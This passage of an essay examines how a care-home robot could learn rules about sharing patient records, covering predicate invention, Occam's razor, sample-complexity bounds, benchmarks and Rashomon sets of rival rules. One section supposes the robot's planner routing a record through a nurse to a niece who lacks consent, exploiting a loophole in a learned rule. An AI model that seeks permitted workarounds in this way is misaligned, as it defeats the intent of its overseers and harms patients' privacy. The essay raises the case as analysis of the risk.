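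The theorem also does not directly apply to programs that people can run. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every string, so a working learner has to approximate it, and Neth argues that different computable approximations do not always converge, even with unlimited data. The theorem is even less applicable to ILP systems, because their mode declarations do not usually amount to a universal language. A concept missing from a restricted vocabulary may be impossible to define, whereas in a universal language it would only lengthen the rule by the length of its definition.

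### Could a learner invent consent for itself?

Some ILP systems can add their own predicates, which researchers call predicate invention. Much of the motivation is practical, since experts usually write the background knowledge by hand, and Cropper and Dumančić point out that good background knowledge can be difficult and expensive to obtain.

The standard example is a program that has to learn "grandparent" from the relations "mother" and "father". Without invention it needs four rules, for a mother's mother, a mother's father, a father's mother and a father's father. Each rule has three literals, so the total is twelve. POPPI, an extension of Popper that Cropper and Morel (2021), in *Predicate Invention by Learning From Failures*, built for this purpose, can learn a shorter program:

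```
inv(X,Y) :- father(X,Y).
inv(X,Y) :- mother(X,Y).
grandparent(X,Z) :- inv(X,Y), inv(Y,Z).
```

This program has seven literals. The new predicate `inv` means "parent", a word the program doesn't contain. Cropper and Morel call invention useful when it leads to a better solution, which for them means one with fewer literals, and necessary when the hypothesis space contains no solution without it. Their experiments allowed at most three rules. Under that limit, a full definition of "grandparent" would require invention, because the version without it has four rules.

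A learner that can invent "parent" might be able to invent "consent" from `signed` and `spoken`, but in the records task this would take more literals. The direct rule has three, while a version with an invented predicate has five (three in the definition and two in the rule that uses it). A rule using "outsider" would be shorter than both.

Invention pays when a concept does more work. Suppose the robot also learns when it may display a photograph of two residents, and the home requires the consent of both. Without a single word for consent, the robot needs a rule for each combination of signed and spoken agreement, which makes four rules with four literals each. Invention halves the total from sixteen literals to eight:

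```
permitted(X) :- shows(X,A,B), inv(A), inv(B).
inv(A) :- signed(A).
inv(A) :- spoken(A).
```

If there are enough judged photographs to rule out every shorter program, a learner could find this one and reuse `inv` in the records task. A designer who wants the robot to learn the concept of consent should therefore teach it several tasks that depend on consent.

Even so, `inv` would mean "signed or spoken", which is not quite consent. It would cover a patient whom the care assistant pressured into signing, and a patient with dementia who says yes to everything. If nobody records pressure or confusion, the learner can't build a predicate that takes them into account.

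The supervisor also has to understand the predicates the program invents. Gentili, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models*, asked language models to replace placeholder names with meaningful ones. All but one of the models named "parent" correctly in the grandparent example. Other predicates were harder. Language models judging the suggestions mostly read a predicate meaning "divisor" as "divisible", the reverse relation. For one family relation, eight of fourteen human judges gave full or half marks to the wrong name "ancestor", although the correct name still scored highest. The method failed on a real chemical dataset in which nearly all the predicates had lost their names.

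These mistakes matter more in ethical rules than in rules about family trees. If a language model names `inv` "consent", a supervisor who reads the rule will probably assume that it excludes signatures obtained by bullying.

In a newer approach, the language model also proposes the predicates. *ADVENT* (2026) describes a system in which a model looks for patterns in structured data and gives the ILP program new predicates with names such as `same_color`. A model trained on many texts about medical ethics might well suggest a predicate for pressure if the data contain some trace of it. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) is optimistic about such combinations but warns that formal verification cannot show that a new predicate corresponds to a real regularity in nature. Similarly, checking a rule that uses the new predicate against the supervisor's verdicts can show that the rule fits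 them, but not that the predicate captures what makes sharing wrong.

### Leaving a term out or putting a moral term in

If the designer leaves out every predicate about consent, the robot can describe a request only by its recipient and the sensitivity of the record. The rule "outsider" fits the four cases. Then a physician asks for a sensitive record without consent, and the supervisor forbids it. In this vocabulary the request has the same description as c2, which she permitted, so no hypothesis fits both verdicts. A learner that tolerates errors will treat one verdict as a mistake, and the supervisor will seem inconsistent even though the fault is a missing predicate.

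Adding every predicate that might matter doesn't solve the problem, because more rules then fit the examples and the search slows down. Cropper and Dumančić consider this trade-off one of the main obstacles to wider use of ILP.

If the vocabulary includes a predicate for harm, the rule "do not harm" has two literals, however many kinds of injury, distress and humiliation count as harm. But somebody then has to decide whether each new situation involves harm. The medical adviser MedEthEx, for example, could apply its principle only after a person had rated the harm in each case.

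The way a term is applied can cover an exception that would otherwise need its own rule, as in the case of the care assistant who pressed a patient into signing. When the robot recorded that signature as consent, it needed a second rule to cover the case. If a nurse instead fills in the consent field and refuses to count a signature given under pressure, "no_consent" covers the case without a second rule. The exception still exists, but it is now part of the nurse's judgement, which neither the learner nor a reader of the rule can see.

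We could go further and give the robot the predicate `wrong`. The rule `forbidden(X) :- wrong(X)` has two literals and fits any set of verdicts if the supervisor applies the term consistently, but the robot learns nothing from it. "Consent" and "harm" contain less moral judgement than `wrong` but more than a bare record of signatures. A predicate that contains more moral judgement makes the intended rule shorter and the robot more dependent on whoever applies the predicate.

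That person may not be available when a request arrives at night. The designer could train a classifier to recognise consent from examples, but many classifiers would fit those examples, so the original problem would recur with "consent" in place of "forbidden". The designer could instead put a definition in the background knowledge, for example that consent requires a signature or spoken agreement, a competent patient and no pressure. The supervisor could read and correct this more easily than a classifier, though somebody must still judge whether the patient is competent.

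Including a moral term in the vocabulary doesn't guarantee that the robot will choose the intended rule either. When the robot had a single word for consent, "no_consent" only tied with "outsider".

### The case for ordinary words

In practice, designers choose words such as "patient", "consent" and "nurse", which people have long used to distinguish situations that call for different treatment. A short rule in those words may therefore be a good guess at what a supervisor means, even if an equally short rule in an arbitrary language would be worthless.

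Goodman's answer to his riddle supports this defence. He thought we should prefer better-entrenched predicates, which are those that people have used more in past generalisations, counting uses of other predicates that apply to the same things. "Green" is better entrenched than "grue", which has no record of such use. *In defense of epicycles* (Endress, 2022) argues from psychology that measures of complexity should build on the basic representations and operations of actual learners. If the supervisor thinks in terms of consent, her rule is more likely to be short under a measure that treats consent as basic than under one that starts from signatures and spoken words.

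Entrenchment works well against grue but helps little in the care home case, because "consent" and "staff" are both familiar words. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Goodman called a hypothesis nonprojectible if the evidence also supports a conflicting hypothesis and neither has better entrenched predicates. By that definition, the robot is not justified in extending either "no_consent" or "outsider" from the four verdicts to the physician's request.

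A word's long history of use also does not show that it makes the right moral distinction. "Next of kin" is a well-entrenched term, and a rule that lets a patient's next of kin see her record would be short. But depending on whom the home lists as next of kin, the rule could give access to a brother she has not spoken to in decades and deny it to the partner she has lived with for thirty years.

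## Whether shorter rules predict new cases better

A rule about next of kin is short and uses familiar words, but following it can still send a patient's record to the wrong person. One such mistake doesn't make preferring short rules a bad policy, because a learner that prefers them might still make fewer mistakes over many tasks than one that doesn't. Most designers of learning programs expect that it will.

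Sterkenburg (2024) recounts in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* that the computer scientist Pedro Domingos separated two claims, both called Occam's razor. The first is that we should prefer the simpler of two hypotheses because simplicity is desirable in itself. A care home can accept this without any theory, since a supervisor can check a rule with two literals at a glance. The second is that if two hypotheses make the same number of errors on the judged cases, the simpler one will probably make fewer errors on new cases.

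The disputed claim is the one about errors. In *Further Experimental Evidence against the Utility of Occam's Razor* (1996), Webb gave a strict version of it, which says that when two classifiers agree on every training case, the simpler one will more often than not be more accurate on new cases. The robot is choosing between two such classifiers, "no_consent" and "both".

### How many judged cases a set of rules needs

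The best-known argument for the predictive claim is a theorem that Anselm Blumer and three colleagues published in 1987. In the theorem's simplest form, the robot chooses from a fixed set H of |H| rules. The theorem assumes that the judged cases and all later requests come at random from the same source. A rule is bad if it gives the wrong verdict on more than a fraction ε of the requests from that source.

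- A particular bad rule gives the right verdict on one random request with a probability below 1 − ε.
- It gives the right verdict on all m judged cases with a probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm).
- H contains at most |H| bad rules, so the probability that any of them fits all m cases is below |H| × e^(−εm).

If we want that last probability to be no more than δ, we can solve for the number of cases:

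```
m ≥ (1/ε) (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))
```

Here m is the number of judged cases, ε is the highest error rate we will tolerate, δ is the risk we accept that a rule with a higher error rate fits every case by chance, and ln is the natural logarithm. With that many cases, we can have confidence 1 − δ that every rule in H that fits them all has an error rate of at most ε.

Suppose the designer allows 20 candidate conditions, tolerates an error rate of 10% and wants 95% confidence, so that ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. There is one rule with no conditions, 20 rules with one and 190 with two, which makes 211 rules with at most two conditions. The learner then needs 10 × (5.35 + 3.00) = 83.5 cases, or 84 in whole numbers. Larger sets need more:

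| Rules the learner may return | Number of rules | Judged cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| at most two conditions | 211 | 84 |
| at most five conditions | 21,700 | 130 |
| any selection of the 20 conditions | 1,048,576 | 169 |
| every way of dividing the situations into forbidden and permitted | 2^1,048,576 | over 7 million |

The number of cases needed grows with the logarithm of the number of rules, so having a hundred times as many rules requires only 46 more cases. The last row shows the learner without a bias, which would need several times as many judged cases as there are situations.

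The published ethical learners had between four and six cases. With six cases and 211 rules, solving the formula for ε gives an error rate of at most 139%, which guarantees nothing because an error rate can't exceed 100%. Using (1 − ε)^m without rounding it up to e^(−εm) lowers the bound to 75%, still above the 50% error rate expected from tossing a coin. Even if H contained only one rule, written by the supervisor, the formula would require 30 random cases to guarantee its accuracy.

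The 95% describes the procedure before anyone has judged the cases, and means that a bad rule would survive at most one time in twenty. It is not the probability that the particular rule the program returned is good.

The error rate also doesn't reflect how serious the errors are. If 5% of requests are emergencies, a rule that gets every emergency wrong and everything else right has an error rate of 5%, which is within the limit ε. Lowering ε to 1% would probably exclude this rule, but the learner would need 835 judged cases instead of 84.

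### The formula counts rules, not conditions

The formula does not include the length of a rule. Short rules benefit only because there are few of them, and any other set of 211 rules would have the same guarantee if the designer fixed it before seeing the cases. She could pick 211 rules at random from the 184,756 that have exactly ten of the 20 conditions and still need only 84 cases.

In a 1978 paper connecting simplicity with prediction, Judea Pearl noted that simplicity was "only incidental" to his analysis. Webb makes the same objection to the later proofs, which would equally support a preference for complex classifiers. Daniel Herrmann has since described an "Anti-Occam algorithm", which chooses from small sets of complex hypotheses and has a similar guarantee.

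The lottery would work badly in practice. A rule with ten conditions forbids only one situation in 1,024, so probably none of the 211 rules would fit the judged cases, and a guarantee about the rules that fit would then apply to nothing. Domingos pointed out that, for small sets in general, the theorem helps only if "by good fortune" one of the rules in the set agrees with the data, and that it doesn't show how to choose the set. Short rules in ordinary words are much more likely to fit than rules drawn by lottery, but that is because the designer knows something about care homes.

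Domingos also appealed to a result that holds for all learners. The sixteen rules that fit the robot's four verdicts split evenly on each of the four unjudged situations, so whatever a learner predicts for those situations, it gets two right on average across the sixteen rules. A learner that prefers short rules therefore does no better on average than one that prefers long rules. Webb accepted the result but replied that real tasks are not a random selection of all possible tasks, because people choose features that they expect to matter. If short rules do predict better, the reason must be the tasks people set.

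### A defence of simple sets of rules

Sterkenburg accepts these objections but still finds an argument for simplicity in learning theory. The argument applies to sets of rules, not individual rules. Its measure of a set's simplicity is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of situations that the rules in the set can label in every possible way.

With the robot's three features, the set of all 256 rules can label the eight situations in every possible way, so its VC dimension is 8. The eight rules that forbid an act when certain chosen features are all present have a VC dimension of 3. They can label three situations in every way if each situation lacks exactly one feature, and a different one, because adding a feature to the rule permits the situation that lacks it and doesn't change the other two verdicts. Labeling four situations in every way would require sixteen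 rules, and the set has only eight.

Unlike a count of literals, the VC dimension does not change when the designer describes the same rules in different words. It can also conflict with how simple the rules seem. The set of all sine curves has an infinite VC dimension, even though each curve has only one adjustable number, its frequency.

We can be assured that a rule's error rate on the judged cases is a good indication of its error rate on new ones only if we choose the rule from a set with a finite VC dimension. The lower the dimension, the better the assurance, but a very small set may not contain a good rule. If the home's rule has three conditions and the designer allows only two, the robot will keep making mistakes however many cases it sees. The theory does not specify how far to restrict the set, so the designer has to rely on what she knows about the home.

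Sterkenburg (2026), in a sequel on regularization, extends the argument to designers who allow a larger set of rules but divide it into groups and give some groups priority. Suppose the designer allows up to five conditions but gives priority to rules with at most two. She splits the 5% risk equally between the 211 short rules and the 21,489 longer ones. By the formula, she then needs 91 cases for a short rule and 137 for a longer one, compared with 130 for any rule without the split. She therefore needs 39 fewer cases if a short rule fits and seven more if none does.

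Sterkenburg calls this reasoning "luckiness". It is attractive because the designer need not believe the home's rule is short, only that she loses little by betting on a short rule if she is wrong. But any other group of 211 rules would give her the same odds if she put it first, and the argument gives no basis for choosing one group over another. A stronger guarantee for the short rule also does not mean that it makes fewer errors than a longer rule that fits the same cases.

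In *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain why the defence does not extend to individual rules. Large neural networks can fit their training data perfectly, even when the labels are random. The set of functions they can learn must therefore be very rich, so the classical guarantees fail. Yet the same networks predict new cases well when the labels are real. Some researchers explain this by a tendency to learn the simplest function that fits the data.

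Sterkenburg and colleagues object that no theorem they know of connects the simplicity of an individual function with good prediction. They think the word "simplicity" makes a substantial assumption look like a familiar principle. The objection also applies to an ILP program that returns the shortest consistent hypothesis, because the program also uses simplicity to choose among hypotheses that fit perfectly.

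### New cases from a different source

The theorem and the defence both assume that the judged cases and the new ones come independently from the same source. Cases for teaching ethics seldom do, because ethicists often write them to illustrate a point, and the four patient cases used to train MedEthEx were clearly not a random sample of refusals. Chosen cases may well teach more than random ones, since a single contrary case can stop a learner from dropping a condition from a rule. The theorem does not account for this because it covers only random cases.

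The source of cases can also change. Suppose that emergencies without consent make up 1% of requests by day and 20% at night. If a robot learned "no_consent" from daytime cases, its error rate will rise from 1% to 20% on the night shift even though its rule stays the same. Sterkenburg mentions such shifts as a threat to the theory, because each guarantee applies to the error rate for one particular source.

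The robot may even cause the change. The philosopher Kevin Kelly, whom Sterkenburg quotes, points out that people act on what they infer, and their actions can change the source of later observations. In the care home, relatives may notice that the robot hands over a record whenever there is a signed form. Some will then press patients to sign, and the robot will meet far more forced signatures than its supervisor did when she judged the cases.

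### Decision trees that improved by growing

Webb tested the predictive claim on decision trees. A decision tree sorts a case by a series of tests, such as whether a patient is over 60, until it reaches a verdict. C4.5, a standard program that builds decision trees, stops adding tests once the tree fits the training cases well enough. Some regions of the tree then contain no training cases, and their verdict is only a by-product of how the program sorted the training cases elsewhere.

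Webb wrote an extension, C4.5X, that adds a test in these empty regions wherever similar cases elsewhere support a different verdict. The larger tree gives the same verdicts as the original on every training case because only the empty regions change.

The procedure is easy to follow in the care home, although Webb's program handled only numerical features. Suppose the supervisor has refused five outsiders, all without consent, and permitted three requests from staff, all with consent. The learner has settled on "no_consent". Nobody has judged a request from an outsider with consent. Such a request resembles the three permitted cases in one way and the five refused cases in another. Webb scores the evidence for a verdict as

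```
(P + 1) / (T + 2)
```

where T is the number of similar cases and P is how many of them have that verdict. Permitting the request scores 4/5 and refusing it scores 6/7, so the procedure adds a refusal. The result is the longer rule "either".

Webb used thirteen datasets, most of them medical. He split each one at random 100 times, with 80% of the cases for training and 20% for testing. He tried the extension on both simplified and unsimplified C4.5 trees, for a total of 26 comparisons. The larger trees were significantly more accurate in fifteen comparisons and significantly less accurate in two. They typically had about 50% more nodes.

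The differences were small. The largest gain was 1.6 percentage points, on a heart disease dataset, and both losses were on one thyroid dataset, where accuracy fell from 99.51% to 99.46%. Still, the predictive claim implies that the smaller trees should have won more often than they lost.

Webb says that the experiment does not favour complexity for its own sake. C4.5X added a test only when there was evidence for it. On eight of the thirteen datasets, the best order was to simplify the tree first and extend it afterwards, so removing unsupported branches helped too. Webb also discusses a comparison by Robert Holte in which very simple rules came within a few percentage points of complex trees on many standard tasks but never beat them.

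If a rule's length doesn't itself affect how well it predicts new cases, something correlated with length may. Webb suggests generality. The MML learner's success with few examples fits this suggestion, since the learner applies an extra penalty to rules that cover too much. Domingos suspected the number of hypotheses a learner tries, because learners that allow complex hypotheses usually try more of them. Jan Zahálka and Filip Železný tested Domingos's suggestion in 2011 with polynomial classifiers on 30 standard datasets. Their results supported it, although they found it difficult to vary complexity and the number of hypotheses separately.

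### Compact and bloated formulas for the same problem

*INDUCTION* (Batzoglou, 2026) provides much stronger evidence for short hypotheses, using a benchmark built to test language models and symbolic programs. Each problem consists of several small worlds. In the main task, each world has five to twelve objects, two properties (P and Q) and two relations (R and S). Labels mark the objects that belong to an unknown concept. The solver receives all the facts and labels and must find one logical formula that picks out exactly the labelled objects in every world.

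Batzoglou made the labels by applying a known formula to randomly generated worlds. One such planted formula is:

```
∀y ( R(x,y) → ∃z S(y,z) )
```

It picks out an object x if everything x has relation R to has relation S to something. A formula's length is the number of nodes in its parse tree, roughly its number of symbols. Batzoglou calls a formula bloated if it is more than 25 nodes longer than the planted one. Bloated formulas often work by treating different cases separately, much like a robot that memorises each request.

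For each of the 375 problems in the main task, Batzoglou generated five further worlds and labelled them with the planted formula. The test was how often a formula that had solved the original problem also matched a new world. Here are the results for four of the models:

| Model | Formulas at most one node longer than the planted one | Longer formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Grok4 | 97.6% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.6% | 24.8% |
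| GPT-5.2 | 88.7% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 84.6% | 73.3% |

Batzoglou compared correct formulas for the same problem, because models might write long formulas mainly for hard problems, where any formula would do badly. The comparison left out exact copies of the planted formula. Compact formulas matched the new worlds 86.9% of the time and bloated ones 12.5%. The compact formula did better on 92% of the problems and worse on 3%.

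Batzoglou compared the shortest correct formula for each problem with the longest, whether or not the longest was bloated, and found a gap of 36.4 percentage points.

The test is also strict, because a formula fails a world if it gets a single object wrong. If we assume ten objects in a world and independent errors, getting 86.9% of worlds right corresponds to getting about 98.6% of objects right, and 12.5% of worlds corresponds to about 81% of objects. A bloated formula might therefore be right about most objects, though it would still make many more errors than a compact one.

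The design of the benchmark explains much of this success. The planted formulas came from about 200 fairly short templates and also labelled the new worlds, so a much longer formula probably contained something that did not belong. Batzoglou also ruled out most of the short formulas that might have fitted by accident. The generator kept a pool of about 1,500 wrong hypotheses and accepted a world only if it ruled out at least one that had survived so far. It then rejected any problem that could be solved by a single property or relation, by a part of the planted formula, or by any formula without "every" or "some".

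Batzoglou had good reason for these filters, because a problem with an easy shortcut would not test much. But nobody filters the cases in a care home this way. The benchmark would have rejected the records example, because the single property "outsider" fits all four of the supervisor's verdicts.

The filters also left very few correct formulas shorter than the planted one. No model found such a formula for more than 3.5% of the problems. The results for compact formulas therefore come almost entirely from formulas of the right length, and provide little evidence about a learner that has found a rule shorter than the intended one.

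Some of the unsuccessful formulas left out too much. A recurring mistake was to replace a condition on every related object with a condition on just one. Suppose the home allows the robot to display a photograph only if everyone pictured has agreed. The same mistake would produce a rule that allows the display if at least one of them has agreed.

### A task where shortcuts survive

In a second task of 200 problems, Batzoglou deliberately allowed some shortcuts. Each problem has seven or eight "yes" worlds, where the formula must match every label, and two or three "no" worlds, where it must mismatch at least one.

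The generator first lists tempting wrong formulas, which are either simple shortcuts or the planted formula with a condition missing or a predicate swapped. Between two and four of them must fit all the "yes" worlds. The generator then builds each "no" world so that its labels fit at least one of those formulas but not the planted one. A solver can therefore use the "no" worlds to rule out wrong formulas that the "yes" worlds allow.

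The best models solved about 80% of these problems, but their formulas rarely captured the concept. Among formulas that solved a problem, those at most one node longer than the planted one matched new "yes" worlds only 7.2% to 16.7% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 1.4% to 9.3% for longer formulas. The compact formulas did a little better, but most were still wrong about the new worlds.

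Batzoglou explains that many formulas can pass this test without being equivalent to the planted one, and that the way the generator selects "yes" worlds can make them easier for simple formulas to fit. Batzoglou also ran ILASP in a restricted form that could express "some" but not "every". It solved 15.7% of problems in the main task and 45.5% in the contrastive task, so a simpler language was often enough to pass.

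This is closer to the care home's situation, where the supervisor's verdicts are also consistent with several short rules, some of which are the intended rule with a condition missing. The comparison is not exact, because a "no" world gives less information than a verdict on a particular request. Still, the two tasks together suggest that a rule's shortness is a good sign that it will predict new cases well if the earlier cases have ruled out the easy shortcuts, but a weak sign otherwise.

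### Whether language models choose the simpler hypothesis

A designer who asks a language model to propose ethical rules might hope that it has learned a sensible preference for simple ones. Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, tested seven models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.4, for this preference. Each question describes a small invented world, with kinds of creature arranged in a tree, and lists some observations. The model must supply the missing facts that would explain them.

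The worlds use made-up names so that the models cannot rely on what they know about real animals, but this example uses real animals for clarity. Three missing facts explain all the observations: Fae is a tiger, all mammals are hairy, and all rodents are mammals. A model could instead keep the first two facts, replace the third with separate claims about rats and squirrels, and add that cats are hairy. This answer also explains all the observations, but it uses five facts instead of three.

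Sun and Saparov score an answer by how much work its hypotheses do on average:

```
quality = (average uses per hypothesis in the answer)
          / (average uses per hypothesis in the intended answer)
```

A use is one appearance of a hypothesized fact in the proofs of the observations. The three intended facts have three uses each. The five facts in the longer answer have 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1, an average of 2, so its quality is 2 divided by 3, or 0.67. An answer that fails to explain the observations scores zero.

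With the shallowest trees and one missing fact, all seven models were more than 80% accurate, both at explaining the observations and at finding the intended hypothesis. Accuracy fell as the trees grew deeper and more facts were missing. In most of these harder cases, the models could still produce hypotheses that explained all the observations, but could not find the simplest ones. Worked examples in the prompt and reinforcement learning on checkable answers helped moderately.

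So a model that proposes rules for the robot may well fit every verdict with an unnecessarily fragmented set, such as separate rules for relatives, neighbours and visitors where one rule about outsiders would do. The test could not address whether the simpler set would be better, because Sun and Saparov made the simplest explanation the right one. Their score also rewards broad hypotheses, not short ones. "All mammals are hairy" is exactly as long as "all cats are hairy", but it explains more. In ethics, a broad hypothesis can also forbid or permit many actions that nobody has judged.

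### The shortest rule of all

A learner can avoid bloated rules without always choosing the shortest rule that fits. Suppose the robot records 20 features of each request and the supervisor has refused six requests. A learner could memorise the refusals with six rules of 20 conditions each, which comes to 126 literals if we count each rule's head. The home's intended rule, which forbids sharing without consent except in an emergency, has three literals. If no judged case involved an emergency, a two-literal rule whose only condition is "no_consent" also fits. Batzoglou's results are a good reason to reject the 126-literal set, but they do not help us choose between the two shorter rules. An exact minimiser such as ILASP always chooses the two-literal rule.

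Webb reports that in 1994 Patrick Murphy and Michael Pazzani compared decision trees that were all consistent with the same training data, using several artificial tasks. The simplest trees predicted new cases less accurately than slightly more complex ones.

In a follow-up a year later, Murphy found that the result depended on the concept behind the data. A preference for simple or complex trees worked well when it matched the complexity of the tree that best described the concept. The simplest trees also did better than the average consistent tree when the data contained irrelevant features, or features that were strongly correlated with the concept but unnecessary for the verdict.

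That last finding is mildly encouraging for the care home, whose records contain many irrelevant features and accidental correlates. But many trees that fit the data are absurd, so doing better than the average consistent tree is a modest result. And if the home makes exceptions for emergencies, court orders and patients who can no longer decide for themselves, its rule may be one of the complex concepts for which Murphy found that preferring simple trees was wrong.

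## How rival rules diverge on new cases and how an agent can respond

A preference for short rules might pay off on average and still leave the care robot with the wrong rule for a particular request. "No_consent", "outsider", "both" and "either" make no errors on the four judged cases, so no test on those cases can separate them. On the four situations that the supervisor has not judged, they give these verdicts:

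| New request | "no_consent" | "outsider" | "both" | "either" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| staff, no consent, sensitive record | forbid | permit | permit | forbid |
| staff, no consent, routine record | forbid | permit | permit | forbid |
| outsider, consent, sensitive record | permit | forbid | permit | forbid |
| outsider, consent, routine record | permit | forbid | permit | forbid |

In every row, two rules give one answer and the other two give the opposite. "No_consent" and "outsider" disagree on all four rows, and so do "both" and "either". If the home meant "no_consent" and the robot learned "outsider", the robot would get every judged case right but every new kind of request wrong.

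The region of disagreement is the set of situations on which at least two of the rival rules give different verdicts. For the robot, these are the four situations the supervisor has not judged. The robot's choice of rival affects its behaviour only inside this region, and the supervisor's verdicts did not settle that choice. A new verdict inside the region always eliminates some of the rivals, while a verdict outside it eliminates either none or all of them.

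### Why new requests fall where the rules disagree

Consent and team membership went together in the requests the supervisor happened to judge, but nothing in the home keeps them together. A physician covering for a colleague may ask about a patient who has signed nothing, and a daughter may arrive with her mother's signed form. If 2% of requests have one feature without the other, the robot has an 87% chance (1 − 0.98^100) of meeting at least one such request in its first hundred.

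A robot that plans its own actions also creates some of the cases it faces. Suppose a niece asks what is wrong with her uncle, who has not consented, and the robot has the goal of getting people's questions answered. All four rules forbid giving her the record, but the robot's planning program could find another way, such as giving the record to a nurse who is willing to tell the niece what it contains. "Outsider" and "both" permit this because the nurse is on the staff. If the robot follows one of these two rules but the home meant "no_consent", the robot's rule is too loose, and the program found this case by searching for plans that the rule permits.

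A planner that uses a learned rule to filter its plans will tend to find the bad plans that the rule mistakenly permits. If the rule rejects a good plan, the planner tries another, but if the rule permits a bad one, the robot may carry it out. Suppose there are 20 ways to reach a goal, all of them wrong, and the rule has a 5% chance of mistakenly permitting each one. A robot that considers only one of them has a 5% chance of acting wrongly. If it checks all 20 and the rule's mistakes are independent, the chance that the rule permits at least one is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

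The mistakes may not be independent. If all 20 plans fail the same condition, the rule may catch all of them or none. Still, a better planner examines more plans, so improving the planner can make the robot behave worse under the same rule.

### Listing the rivals instead of keeping one

The robot can respond to a disagreement between rules only if it can detect it, and a program that returns a single rule does not reveal any disagreement. The simplest remedy is to list all the shortest hypotheses. After finding the lowest score, an answer set solver can list every solution with that score. For the robot, these are "no_consent" and "outsider". The list is complete only if the program has not discarded equally good rules before the search, as FastLAS may do.

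This list still leaves out "both", which is only one literal longer, and it seems rash to dismiss a rule over one literal. Researchers who work on readable models have studied a broader collection, the Rashomon set, which contains every model whose score is within a chosen tolerance of the best. Leo Breiman named the effect behind it after Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which, as Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, recount, four characters describe the same crimes in entirely different ways. In symbols, the set is

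```
R = { h in H : score(h) ≤ score(best) + ε }
```

Here H is the hypothesis space, a lower score is better, and ε is the tolerance. The score may count only errors, or also penalize length. If we require the right verdict in every judged case and allow any length, R is the version space.

Ciaperoni, Xiao and Gionis (2024), in *Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule Set Models*, study hypotheses of the same form as the robot's, in which any case that no rule covers gets the opposite verdict. They score a set of rules S by

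```
f(S) = (wrong verdicts / judged cases) + λ × (number of rules in S)
```

and keep every S with a score of at most θ. Their program, BBenum, starts with no rules and adds candidate rules one at a time in a fixed order. At each step it computes a lower bound b(S), which leaves out one kind of error. In the robot's terms, b(S) counts the permitted cases that S forbids, but not the forbidden cases that S misses. Adding rules can repair a missed case, but it can't undo a mistaken prohibition or make the set smaller. No extension of S can therefore score less than b(S), and if b(S) is above θ, BBenum drops S and all its extensions.

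We can run this by hand for the robot, with λ = 0.1 and θ = 0.2. The four candidates, in order, are `sensitive`, `no_consent`, `outsider` and `both`, so there are sixteen possible sets of candidates.

- The rule about sensitive records forbids c2, so its bound is 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.35. BBenum drops it along with the seven sets that extend it.
- The empty set misses both forbidden cases and scores 0.5, which is too high.
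- Each of the other three rules scores 0.1 alone, and any two of them score 0.2. All three together would score 0.3, and a check that looks one rule ahead spares the program from trying them.

Six sets remain. Two are duplicates, because adding "both" to "no_consent" or to "outsider" changes no verdicts. The other four are the rivals in the table.

Ciaperoni and colleagues ran BBenum on real data with 30 candidate rules. It found 21 sets of rules that met the limit for COMPAS, a much-studied dataset on US criminal defendants and whether they reoffended. It found 15 for mushroom data, 364 for voting data and 2,807 for credit data. Each run took less than a tenth of a second. Without the bounds, the search took over eight hours on three of the datasets and did not finish on COMPAS within twelve hours. The counts are small partly because of the heavy penalty on each rule, and they grow exponentially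 as θ rises.

Mata, Kanamori and Arimura (2022), in *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists*, show that the number of rule lists that count as good depends heavily on how much extra error is tolerated. A rule list is a chain of "if", "else if" and "else" rules. In about 18 minutes, they found 23,354 lists of up to three rules for the COMPAS data on defendants, allowing an error rate up to 15 percentage points above that of a reference list. The reference list misclassified about 34.8% of the training cases, and giving every defendant the same answer misclassified about 44.8%. Lists no better than a constant answer therefore began to qualify at a tolerance of 10 points. The count doubled from 5,679 to 11,446 as the tolerance rose from 9 to 10 points. About half of the 23,354 lists qualified only at tolerances above 10 points, so they made more errors than a constant answer.

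Sets of near-best decision trees can be far larger. The program TreeFARMS found about 100 million near-best trees for a small puzzle dataset in 46 seconds (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022, *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*). In the same time, a program that samples trees at random found 488 different ones. Xin and colleagues also trained ordinary tree learners on many subsets of the data, and most of the resulting trees were not good enough to be in the set. Retraining a learner a few times and comparing the results is therefore an unreliable way to look for rivals.

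### What the listing costs

*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* calls complete listing "generally intractable" (2026), though feasible for small trees and sets of rules. A designer may not need the complete list, because the method in *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) produces trees in order of score, so the designer can stop after, say, the best hundred.

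Another option is to accept an incomplete set of near-best trees. Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, report that SORTeD took over 34 hours on a dataset with 472 yes-or-no features, while their approximate method, PRAXIS, took 35 seconds. Wherever they could compare PRAXIS with an exact method, it found more than 98% of the near-best trees on average. That is probably good enough for estimating how often trees disagree. It is less reassuring for a robot that will act unless a rival rule forbids the action, because the only rule that forbids it could be among those PRAXIS missed.

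A list can also be complete for the chosen features and still omit sensible rivals. Most earlier programs for listing trees needed the designer to turn each number into a few yes-or-no questions. When Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026) gradually added possible cut-off points on eight datasets in *ArborEnum*, they found more near-best trees, more cases on which the trees conflicted and, on some datasets, more features that mattered. For example, if the care home robot records only whether a consent form is more than a year old, the list can't include a rule that rejects forms more than six months old.

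### Measuring how much rivals disagree

Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, use the term predictive multiplicity for problems where models that do about equally well give conflicting predictions. They measure it against a baseline, the model that somebody would actually use:

- Ambiguity is the share of cases on which at least one rival contradicts the baseline.
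- Discrepancy is the largest share of cases on which any single rival contradicts it.

Suppose the robot's language allows only one rule, a limit that excludes "either", and the robot uses "both". "No_consent" differs from "both" on the two requests from staff, and "outsider" differs from it on the two from outsiders. Ambiguity is 100%, because at least one rival differs from "both" in each of the four unjudged situations. Discrepancy is 50%, because no single rival differs from it in more than two.

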